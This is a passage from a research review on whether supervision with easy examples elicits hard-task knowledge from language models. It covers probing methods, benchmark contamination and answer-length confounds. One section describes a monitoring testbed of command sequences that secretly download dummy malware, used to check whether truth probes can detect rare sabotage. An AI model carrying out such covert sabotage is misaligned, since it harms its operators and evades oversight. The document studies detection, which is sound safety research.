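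Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, make the strongest claim for hard examples. They trained models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem. Models gained up to 47% from training on the 10% of problems that the base model failed most often, compared with 3% to 15% from training on easy problems. Only models trained on hard problems improved meaningfully on AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition.

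Their explanation is that GRPO can only learn from a problem when some attempts succeed and others fail. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 95% of the time, all eight will be correct in about two-thirds of cases, and the algorithm learns nothing from them. If it solves the problem 30% of the time, the results will be mixed in about 94% of cases. Models also improve quickly on easy problems, which removes the few failures they had.

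This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, whose policy got worse at hard problems after reinforcement learning on them. But Pikus and colleagues' explanation would predict both results if their own hard problems were sometimes solvable and many of Sun and colleagues' were almost never solved. Pikus and colleagues define "hard" relative to the particular model before training, so the same problem could be hard for one model and easy for another.

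The three studies use different measures of success and different definitions of difficulty. None of them shows that labels on easy problems do little to elicit what a model already knows. Pikus and colleagues come closest, but their result depends on how their training algorithm produces a learning signal, and it might not apply to solved examples in a prompt.

### Tests on less convenient data

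Canavan and colleagues accept that easy-to-hard methods and unsupervised elicitation do well on standard benchmarks, but object that these benchmarks have three convenient properties. Truth is the most noticeable difference between the statements a model has to judge, the training set has similar numbers of true and false statements, and the model can give a definite answer to every question. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

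Every method in the study gives a statement a truth score without letting the model reason first. The prompting methods compare the probabilities of a positive and a negative answer, such as "True" and "False". One of them, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, uses the model's own answers as solved examples in its next prompt and repeats this several times.

The probing methods add "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to another and record the model's activations, φ⁺ and φ⁻. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from φ⁺ and the average of all the "No" activations from φ⁻, so that the word itself has little influence. The truth score is then wᵀ(φ⁺ − φ⁻), and the methods differ in how they choose the direction w:

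- The easy-to-hard probe learns it from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels. It looks for a direction that gives the two copies opposite and confident scores.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) also uses no labels. It takes the direction along which the differences between the copies vary most.

Canavan and colleagues compared these with random directions and with methods that had correct labels for the hard task. They ran most experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and some on the 70B version. The study covers both kinds of method, but only the number-comparison probe relies on easy labels alone. Comparing numbers is also a different task from the test tasks, whereas Hase and colleagues generally used easier questions from the same subject. This makes the study a severe test of easy-to-hard generalization, but a poor guide to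 how well easy examples closer to the test tasks would work.

#### When something stands out more than the truth

The first experiment used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the method had to pick the correct one. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random so that the feature revealed nothing about which was correct. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the others, they changed the solution's punctuation or tense.

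The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points with the altered punctuation and less than 2 with the altered tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with an authority is more prominent in the model's activations than punctuation or tense, so methods are more likely to learn it instead of the truth.

They found a larger problem in data where the competing feature was already present. LIAR is a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated. Every method tracked political stance when the prompt was about political stance. But when the prompt was about factual correctness, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still tracked political stance more closely than correctness. In a collection of comments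 from news sites, almost every method tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

These results are a problem for the theory that easy examples work by leading the model to its internal representation of truth. Training a probe only on true and false statements about numbers should not have led it to favor political stance. But another possible explanation for the LIAR result is that an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of the political statements are true.

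Earlier research had found the same weakness in methods that use no labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that features other than knowledge can satisfy the consistency condition behind CCS, and reports experiments in which such methods found whatever feature was most prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes an extreme case, using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's algorithm couldn't discover this preference because it has nothing to do with how a model usually rates poems. Labelled easy examples would at least show the model what to look for, an advantage of easy-to-hard generalization over methods with no labels.

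#### When nearly all the training examples are alike

A developer who wants to detect rare sabotage will have many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, written mostly by GPT-4o mini. Some were honest attempts at a task, and others secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. They trained the methods on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and tested whether the methods scored safe sequences higher than malicious ones.

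They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. The probe never uses the training sequences, so their imbalance can't affect it. On the smaller model, the probe scored only 0.67, though CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

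Imbalanced data is thus mainly a problem for unsupervised methods. In this experiment, it is an argument for using easy labels, at least with a larger model. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog summary of the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to prominent but irrelevant features such as length.

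The dataset also has a possible shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore get some of the answers right by recognizing the weaker model's style.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. In theory, CCS and PCA should fail at both extremes. If every solution is wrong, "No" is always the right answer, so subtracting the averages for "Yes" and "No" should remove the information about truth along with the influence of the words. Both methods did worse when all the solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

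#### When there is no definite answer

The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²],

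where G is the set of scores on GSM8K, P is the set of scores on political claims, and μG and μP are their averages. The value is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores all lie close to the GSM8K average.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the political and mathematical scores have the same mean, a value of 60% implies that the standard deviation of the political scores is about 80% of that of the mathematical ones, so the methods were nearly as confident about matters of opinion as about arithmetic.

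The methods failed for different reasons. Some unsupervised probes had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to the unrealistic mixture of subjects. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal claims as correct. This second failure is more worrying because a developer who didn't know the right answers might take the model's confidence as evidence that it was correct.

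#### How much ensembles helped

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible improvements. One was to combine many probes, in case some tracked the truth. They used 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading PCA directions. In one version, they gave each probe a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the majority so far.

The other was to combine unsupervised methods with easy labels. They trained some probes to satisfy the CCS condition on the hard data while also fitting the number-comparison labels. They also built ensembles that weighted each probe by how well it did on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task got about 55 times as much weight as one at chance. This approach uses the unlabelled hard data to find features that might matter, and the easy labels to help choose among them.

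These methods sometimes helped. The PCA ensembles were the only methods to track factual correctness more closely than political stance on LIAR, but they did not solve the corresponding problem with the news comments. No method did reliably well on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic. They add that nobody would have the correct labels that exposed these failures in real use, so a method could fail unnoticed. Their study doesn't include fine-tuned models or reward models, so it doesn't directly test the systems that Sun and colleagues built.

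### The facts in dispute

Both camps accept that transfer can weaken when the gap in difficulty is large. They disagree about how much of the measured success, or failure, is really due to the difficulty of the training examples. That depends on four questions of fact, one for each kind of confound:

- Had the models already seen the hard test items? Both camps use public benchmarks, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out overlap with the pretraining data. They expect comparisons between bins to reduce the problem, but say that only test items collected after the models' training data would eliminate it.
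- Do hard items need a different kind of answer from easy ones? If they do, a model that does badly far from its training bin may have learned the wrong format or length of answer, and not have failed to cope with the difficulty.
- Are the items in the hard split actually hard, and for whom? The same benchmark can show strong transfer under a human measure of difficulty and weak transfer under one based on the failures of language models.
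- How much could any supervision have improved the score? Kordi and colleagues report gains over the zero-shot score, and a small gain could mean that easy examples transfer badly, or that the model had little left to gain from examples of any difficulty.

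## Whether the models had already seen the hard test items

Public benchmarks stay on the web for years, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether their test questions were in the training data of Llama-2-70b and the other open models. Some of the correct answers they attribute to generalization could therefore have come from memorization.

A memorized answer has no value for oversight, even if it is in a sense knowledge that supervision can elicit. The problems that matter for oversight are ones nobody has solved, so their answers can't be in any training data. The useful figure is therefore the SGR on hard items that are new to the model. Contamination can make the measured SGR higher or lower than this figure, or leave it unchanged, depending on which versions of the model produce the memorized answers.

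### How memorized answers change SGR

Suppose that contaminated items make up a share c of the hard test set. Each score is then a weighted average over clean and contaminated items. If F, E and H are the scores of the floor, the easy arm and the hard arm, with subscript 0 for clean items and 1 for contaminated ones, then

SGR = [(1 − c)(E₀ − F₀) + c(E₁ − F₁)] / [(1 − c)(H₀ − F₀) + c(H₁ − F₁)].

If the model reproduces memorized answers equally well with and without supervision, F₁, E₁ and H₁ are equal. The terms for contaminated items disappear, the factor (1 − c) cancels, and the SGR is the same as on clean items alone. Contamination still inflates all three scores, so the easy-trained model looks more competent than it is, but the comparison between easy and hard labels remains valid.

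The result is different if supervision releases the memorized answers. A model might fail to give a memorized answer to a zero-shot prompt, for instance because the prompt looks nothing like the web page that contained the problem. A few solved examples of any difficulty might be enough to fix this. Both arms would then do equally well on the contaminated items and better than the floor. Those items would have an SGR of 100%, which pulls the overall figure towards 100%. Here is an example in which 20% of the items are contaminated:

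| | Contaminated items | Clean items | All hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| Easy arm | 90% | 42% | 51.6% |
| Hard arm | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| SGR | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Easy supervision provides only a fifth of the benefit of hard supervision on new items, but the experimenter would report three-fifths. Contaminated items make up only a fifth of the test, but they get half the weight in the overall SGR because they account for 8 of the 16 points between the floor and the ceiling.

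This makes experiments with a small gap between floor and ceiling especially vulnerable. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised Llama-2-70b's score on Hase and colleagues' full MMLU test from 48.3% to 56.8%. If supervision raised the score on contaminated items by 40 points, as in the table, the entire gain could come from contamination of about 21% of the questions. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the size of the gain doesn't rule it out.

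Contamination can also make transfer look worse. Hard examples might lead the model to give memorized answers when easy examples don't, perhaps because the hard ones look more like the leaked items. If the easy arm in the table had stayed at 50% on the contaminated items, its overall score would have been 43.6% and the SGR only 10%.

Kordi and colleagues measure gains over the zero-shot score instead of SGR, and contamination affects these differently. If a model answers 30% of the items in a bin from memory, a gain of 10 points on the clean items becomes a gain of 7 points on the whole bin. If the model had memorized more of the hard items, gains would therefore shrink on harder bins even if transfer were perfect. Comparing models trained on different bins but tested on the same one avoids this problem, because the gains all shrink by the same factor. But if fine-tuning on any bin makes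 the model produce memorized answers it didn't give zero-shot, it adds the same number of points whichever bin the model trained on, and transfer appears to fade less than it does.

### Signs that supervision releases memorized answers

One result in the easy-to-hard experiments looks like this. Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b, Mixtral and Qwen-72B on the hard questions in StrategyQA, each with no examples, easy examples and hard examples. Qwen scored 85.1% and 84.9% in the two conditions with examples. The other seven scores, including Qwen's score with no examples, were between 55.7% and 67.1%. Qwen's SGR was therefore within about a percentage point of 100%.

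Hase and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had trained it on StrategyQA, with step-by-step reasoning included. This would explain why easy and hard examples each raised its score by at least 18 points, while the other two models never scored above 67.1%. Part of the rise probably came from reasoning step by step before answering, which the supervised runs did and the unsupervised baseline did not. Qwen's near-perfect SGR is therefore poor evidence that easy labels transfer to hard questions.

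Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, directly tested newer Qwen models for memorization. They gave each model only the first part of a problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and concerns whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question correctly and gave the right answer, 7, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

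With the first 60% of each problem as the prompt, the models reproduced the rest exactly at these rates:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 is a selection of 500 test problems from MATH. AMC and AIME are American competitions. The last two rows contain problems published after the Qwen2.5 models. The sharp drop on those problems is hard to explain except by memorization, because a model that could guess how mathematics problems usually continue would have done so on the new problems too.

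Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is weaker evidence of memorized answers, because a model that has reconstructed a question can then solve it. But Wu and colleagues found that the model's responses often contained coherent worked solutions, and suggest that its training data included web pages with both problems and solutions.

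The same study supports the idea that almost any training can lead a model to produce answers it has memorized. Putting MATH-500 problems into Qwen's official chat format substantially lowered the base models' scores. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to about its level without that format, and Wu and colleagues interpret most of this gain as adaptation to the format. Even random rewards raised the score, though they gave no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic. If training that carries no information about mathematics can raise scores on memorized problems, training on easy labels can too.

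This matters most for Kordi and colleagues' results, because a difference in contamination could explain why their Qwen2.5 models transferred better on GSM8K than their Llama models. But Wu and colleagues' main tests did not include GSM8K, so this explanation is only a possibility.

Wu and colleagues also didn't break down the MATH-500 results by difficulty. AIME problems are generally harder than AMC problems, and the Qwen models completed fewer of them, but each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, and the 2024 set is fairly recent.

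### Whether hard items leak more often

The best evidence by difficulty comes from Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, who created the models that Sun and colleagues later used. They published the mathematical text on which they had trained the models, so they could search it for the MATH test set. They counted a problem as overlapping if any run of 30 consecutive words or symbols in its statement or solution also occurred in a training document, and then tested the 34-billion-parameter model on problems with and without an overlap. Dividing their counts by the number of test problems at each level gives the rate of overlap:

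| Level | Test problems | With overlap | Share | Accuracy with overlap | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 437 | 11 | 2.5% | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 894 | 28 | 3.1% | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 1,131 | 56 | 5.0% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 1,214 | 94 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 1,324 | 181 | 13.7% | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The overlap rate is more than five times as high at level 5 as at level 1. In Sun and colleagues' split, 3.9% of easy problems and 10.8% of hard ones overlap. If this pattern is typical, the hard test set is the most contaminated part of a benchmark, and a contamination rate measured on the whole benchmark underestimates the contamination in an easy-to-hard experiment's test set.

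Some of the increase may be due to length. A 70-word text contains 41 runs of 30 words, and a 35-word text contains six. A 25-word text contains none, so the search would miss even an exact copy. If harder problems have longer statements, they have more chances to match, and the search misses fewer of them. Length matters mainly for the statements, because about 7% of them overlapped with the training data, compared with 0.6% of the solutions.

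An overlap also doesn't mean that the training data included the answer. Azerbayev and colleagues read 100 of the matches between a problem statement and a web page. Forty-one of the pages had no solution, and another nine gave a wrong answer or none. The remaining 50 gave the correct answer, nearly always with a different solution from the official one.

The model did not clearly do better on problems with an overlap. Its accuracy on them was slightly higher at levels 1 and 3 and slightly lower at the other levels. Azerbayev and colleagues conclude that an overlap did not mean the model had produced a memorized answer. They put four solved examples in the prompt, so this tested a lightly supervised model and not only the floor.

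This is reassuring about Sun and colleagues' results, but not conclusive. The level 5 comparison rests on only 11 correct answers among the 181 overlapping problems, so it could easily miss an advantage of three percentage points, which is about half the model's accuracy at that level. Sun and colleagues also trained the models much more heavily, which might bring out more of any advantage from having seen the test problems. The search covered only the data that Azerbayev and colleagues added to Code Llama. Meta built Code Llama on Llama 2, whose pretraining data it has not disclosed.

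### Duplicates in different words

Searches for matching text miss problems that have the same content in different words. Researchers call these problems semantic duplicates and call their presence in training data soft contamination. In 2026, a group searched for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They compared texts by meaning instead of wording and had another language model judge the closest matches. They searched all the data from later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data. They still found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

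Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates, the reverse of the pattern in the Llemma search. Both findings could be right, because many people independently write equivalent simple exercises, whereas a difficult competition problem probably spreads mainly through copying and discussion. Whether a benchmark's hard items are more contaminated than its easy ones may therefore depend on what counts as a duplicate.

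The group also measured how much semantic duplicates help, using MuSR, one of the benchmarks in Kordi and colleagues' study. They had found no duplicates of it in Olmo's training data, so they could add their own. They wrote 500 reworded versions of half of the MuSR problems, mixed them into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, and compared the resulting model with one fine-tuned on clean data. The contaminated model scored 16.9 percentage points higher on the problems with reworded versions and 11.4 points higher on the other half. Its score on a similar benchmark did not change. Two Qwen models also improved by about 10 points on the half without duplicates.

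The gain on the other half complicates the formula for SGR, which divides items into contaminated and uncontaminated ones. If seeing duplicates of some hard items helps the model solve others from the same benchmark, the whole hard test is affected. The model has then practiced on hard items before the experiment begins, so neither its floor nor its easy arm is free of hard supervision.

### Less obvious routes

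Contamination can also distort difficulty ratings. An item that has leaked into the training data of the models used to rate it looks easier than it is under IRT difficulty or Hase and colleagues' model-based measure.

Memorization can greatly lower an item's estimated difficulty. Suppose an item has an IRT difficulty of 2, so that models with an ability of 0 have a 12% chance of answering it correctly. If half of these models have memorized the answer and always give it, the group gets it right 56% of the time. Fitting the item's difficulty to that group's responses would give about −0.2, moving the item from the hard end of the scale to near the middle.

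Measuring difficulty this way therefore removes some leaked items from the hard test set, which makes the test cleaner. But it also moves them into the easy arm's training set, which then includes some problems that are hard for a model that hasn't seen them. The real difficulty gap is then smaller than it appears, and transfer may look too strong. However, a model may learn little from a training example whose answer it has already memorized, which would make transfer look too weak. Uneven leakage could also be one reason Kordi and colleagues found so little correlation between human and model difficulty.

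School grades and competition levels don't have this problem because people assigned them without using language models. But this also means that leaked items stay in the hard test set, so studies that rely on human difficulty labels are more exposed to the bias in the worked example.

The easy training data can also contain hidden supervision from harder material. Sun and colleagues' worked solutions came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on far more than easy mathematics, possibly including the MATH test problems. A solution to a level 2 problem probably won't contain the answer to a level 5 problem, but it can show a way of breaking down problems or checking steps that GPT-4 or ChatGPT learned from harder material.

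This doesn't necessarily raise the easy arm's score relative to the hard arm's, because GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote the solutions for both. But if a solution is useful mainly because it shows the writer's method, and easy solutions show it nearly as well as hard ones, the two arms will get similar scores. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students learned about equally well from a teacher's feedback on easy and hard problems, which suggests this is possible.

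A clean comparison would use solutions written by people at the level of the easy problems. Hase and colleagues came closer because people wrote the worked solutions in their GSM8K and StrategyQA prompts. Their results suggest that easy supervision can help without a stronger model as the teacher, though not necessarily as much as in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

### When the model has seen the kind of problem

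Even a model that has never seen a test item or a duplicate of it will have seen many problems like it. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and list it among the ways their experiments may differ from the future situation. They point out that their models may have encountered many of the tasks at least indirectly, for example in questions on online forums. Text written by people can't contain examples of abilities that no person has, so a future model would have to acquire those abilities in some other way, and they might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference could make their results too optimistic.

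Pretraining leakage is a wider problem than contamination, so removing test items from the training data doesn't solve it. A model pretrained on thousands of solved college physics problems has already received a form of hard supervision. If high-school examples then help it with college physics, that may be only because people who could solve the hard problems had already written out the solutions. Easy labels might help much less in a field where no such solutions exist.

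Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that pretraining matters, though they studied weak supervisors rather than easy labels. They tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Only later checkpoints surpassed their weak supervisors. Success also correlated with how clearly the model represented general concepts as directions in its activations.

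That correlation fits the view that supervision elicits general knowledge rather than memorized answers. But later checkpoints have also trained on more text, so they have had more chances to memorize answers. The same method could help separate the two explanations if the training data is public, because an experimenter could find when the model encountered each test item and measure SGR just before and after. A sudden rise would suggest memorization, while a gradual one would suggest general learning.

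### What the remedies change besides exposure

Hase and colleagues recommend hard test items that are private or that appeared after the model's pretraining data was collected. New items remove direct exposure, as the zeros for the newest problems in Wu and colleagues' tests show, but they may also differ from old items in other ways.

In *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark that they can keep refreshing with theorems from new mathematics papers. An automated process selects theorems with a single exact answer and turns them into questions. To look for contamination, the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o-mini on two sets of theorems, one from 2022 papers and the other from papers that came out after the models' training data ended. If the models had memorized the older theorems, they should have done worse on the newer ones, but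 they did better.

Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that mathematical research became easier in those years. They prefer the explanation that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics from just before the cutoff, which made them more familiar with the topics of recent papers. A difference between old and new items therefore can't measure contamination by itself, because familiarity with the topic can hide the contamination.

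An easy-to-hard experiment can avoid this problem by measuring the floor, the easy arm and the hard arm on the same new items, so that it never compares scores across dates. The main difficulty is getting enough data, because the hard arm also needs hard training examples, which should come from the same source. The RealMath process produces about 70 questions a month, so an experiment with 160 training examples per arm, as in Hase and colleagues' study, would use up more than two months' output before it had any test items.

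SGR may also be impossible to measure, because its denominator is zero if hard supervision doesn't raise the score. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 500 of their research questions and tested it on the other 133, but its accuracy did not improve. This suggests that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, so a few hundred labels, easy or hard, had nothing to elicit.

Rewriting old items is quicker than waiting for new ones, but it can change how hard they are. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) show this in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*. They wrote 1,000 additions of two numbers in seven wordings and gave them to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat. The model did best when the question began "Find the sum of" and worst when it began "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

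They then deliberately contaminated the model by fine-tuning it on 700 of the additions, each in one of the seven wordings. For some number lengths, the model did better on new additions in an easy wording than on leaked additions in a hard one. Scores on reworded items could therefore drop because the new wording is harder, or stay the same because an easier wording offsets the lost benefit of memory. The study covers only one small model and one very simple task, but the problem is likely to be worse for longer questions, which leave more room for changes in wording.

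Rewording has another weakness, because a reworded item is a semantic duplicate of the original. The MuSR experiment showed that training on reworded problems raises scores on the originals, and training on the originals may well raise scores on reworded problems. Replacing the numbers or facts in a problem reduces the benefit of memory more than rewording does, but it can also change the difficulty. Experimenters would need to measure the difficulty of the new versions again, preferably with people or a model that hasn't seen the originals.

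The last remedy is to drop any test item that a search has flagged. This makes the test easier if hard items overlap more often. In the Llemma data, nearly half of the overlapping problems are at level 5, compared with a quarter of the others. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 16% of the overlapping problems and 25% of the rest, but the table shows no sign within levels that seeing a problem in training made the model worse at it. Dropping the overlapping problems would raise the model's overall score from 24.4% to 25.0% because the remaining problems are a little easier.

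Experimenters can correct for this by comparing flagged and unflagged items within each level, or by giving each level the weight it had before items were dropped. Dropping items also shrinks hard test sets that are already small, such as the 333 GSM8K problems and 427 StrategyQA questions in Hase and colleagues' study. A search for matching text also misses semantic duplicates.

It may therefore be better to keep the flagged items and calculate SGR separately for flagged and unflagged items of equal difficulty. A much higher SGR on the flagged items would suggest that supervision was eliciting memorized answers. Hase and colleagues couldn't do this because they had no access to Llama 2's pretraining data, but researchers could with Olmo 3.

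## Answer format and length as hidden differences between easy and hard items

The answer to every StrategyQA question is "yes" or "no". If an experimenter ranks the questions by the number of characters in the answer, every "no" counts as easy and every "yes" as hard. A model trained on the easy questions sees only "no" and will probably learn to give that answer to everything, which scores 0% on the hard test. One trained on the hard questions can score 100% by always answering "yes". With a floor of 60%, the SGR would be (0 − 60) / (100 − 60), or −150%, even though neither model had learned anything about trivia. Hase and colleagues saw that answer length would split the questions this way and left out that comparison.

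Other benchmarks can have milder versions of this problem, which make transfer look weaker than it is. Format can also make transfer look stronger. Without examples, a pretrained model may know an answer but write it in a form that the grader marks wrong, and examples of any difficulty can fix this. Suppose that learning the format adds g points to the score of both arms, while the content of the examples adds e points to the easy arm and h points to the hard arm. Then

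SGR = (g + e) / (g + h).

Suppose that, excluding any effect of format, training on easy examples gains e = 2 points and training on hard examples gains h = 10. The SGR is then 20%. If learning the format adds 20 points to each arm, the SGR rises to 22/30, or 73%, even though the gain from easy examples, excluding format, is still only a fifth of the gain from hard ones.

### Whether harder items have longer answers

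Kordi and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between an item's IRT difficulty and the length of its correct answer in characters. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Besides their main benchmarks, they included IFEval, a test of following instructions, and GPQA-Extended, a larger version of GPQA.

| Benchmark | Correlation between answer length and IRT difficulty |
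|---|---|
| MATH (level 5) | 0.56 |
| MuSR | −0.13 |
| IFEval | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

Hard items have longer answers on MATH but somewhat shorter ones on MMLU-Pro, so length could bias the results differently on each. The difference on MATH appears even though all the problems come from the same competition level. The number of reasoning steps has almost no correlation with difficulty on these problems (−0.08), so problems with longer answers may be harder for some reason other than needing more steps. For example, a long expression gives a model more chances to write a correct answer in a form the grader doesn't recognize.

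On MMLU-Pro, questions with short answers may be harder because many of those answers are numbers the model has to calculate. One question in the hardest bin asks how many people a pollster must survey for a margin of error of 2.5%, and its options include both 1,536 and 1,537.

Hase and colleagues found a related exception on their MMLU science questions, where Llama-2-70b's accuracy did not fall as answers got longer. The "hard" questions in a split by answer length were no harder for the model, so a high SGR on that split is weak evidence of easy-to-hard generalization on MMLU.

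BBH tasks require different kinds of answers, a problem more like StrategyQA's. In the easiest bin, one item is to evaluate "(not True) and True and False", and the answer is "False". Other BBH tasks have lettered options. If some tasks are mostly in the easy bins and others mostly in the hard ones, a model trained on one bin sees different answer formats from those in a distant bin. This could partly explain why training on the hardest BBH bins lowered scores on easy questions.

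### Length and style in the training examples

Experimenters usually give both arms the same number of examples, but hard examples may contain more text. On GSM8K, Hase and colleagues put eight solved problems in each prompt. Easy problems had two or three steps and hard ones had six to eleven, so the easy prompt contained 16 to 24 steps of reasoning and the hard prompt 48 to 88. The hard prompt therefore had at least twice as many steps, which could account for some of the hard arm's advantage and make the SGR of 79% too low.

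The easy prompt could also have taught the model to stop after two or three steps. The model didn't always stop that early, since it solved the eight-step problem about the hired driver after seeing only short examples. But one success doesn't show how often it stopped too soon on other problems.

Solutions can differ in style as well as length. Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the official MATH solutions made all of their models much worse, so they had Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B write many solutions to each problem, and replaced the official solution whenever one of these reached the correct answer. Sun and colleagues also avoided the official solutions, because they tend to skip steps and are hard for a model to imitate.

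This was a sensible repair, but it may have created a new difference between the bins. The models would have failed more often on the hardest problems, so those bins probably kept more official solutions. A model trained on the hardest MATH bin may then do badly because of the solutions' style, which would make hard training data look less useful than it is.

### Output limits

Experimenters limit how many tokens a model can write because long outputs are expensive. If the limit cuts off a solution before the final answer, the model gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. This happens most often on items that need long solutions.

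Hase and colleagues limited outputs to 100 tokens for StrategyQA and 300 for GSM8K. They chose the shortest limits that didn't lower performance on the hard test. This protects well against cutting off hard solutions, but it uses hard labels that a developer wouldn't have in practice. A developer could instead raise the limit until almost no outputs reach it, which requires no labels.

Kordi and colleagues limited generated answers to 256 tokens, even though their benchmarks included level 5 competition mathematics. If this limit cut off many solutions, fine-tuning could raise a model's score just by making its answers shorter, or lower it by making them longer. Reporting how often each model reached the limit in each bin would show whether this mattered.

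Length limits during training can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues used a maximum of 768 tokens for most of their fine-tuning. Longer solutions, which are more likely to belong to hard problems, would be incomplete or missing from the training data. The model trained on all five levels would then have received less supervision on hard problems than its description suggests.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

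Researchers argued publicly in 2025 about whether models were failing at reasoning or only at writing long answers. The dispute began when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They faced the same problem of telling difficulty apart from length, although they didn't train models on easy puzzles.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

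Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at around eight disks, and their accuracy soon dropped to near zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limitations in reasoning.

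*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the list of moves for n disks alone needs about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. This is about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the latter exceeds the limit. Someone who repeated the experiment also saw models explain that they were stopping to keep the answer short.

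Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a reliable estimate.

The token limit can't explain the earliest failures, because the list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. The programming test also measures something different from the original test. The program is a standard textbook exercise that a model may have memorized, and Shojaee and colleagues had already found that giving models the algorithm did not enable them to carry it out.

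There is another way for length to cause failure, even without a limit. If a model writes each token correctly with probability p and can't fix its mistakes, its chance of writing T correct tokens in a row is

P(all correct) = p^T.

If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999 and uses 10 tokens per move, its chance of writing a perfect Tower of Hanoi move list is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 1.7% for twelve. Accuracy collapses even though the model is equally reliable at every move. Lawsen mentions this calculation but considers it too pessimistic, since models can detect their limitations and adapt.

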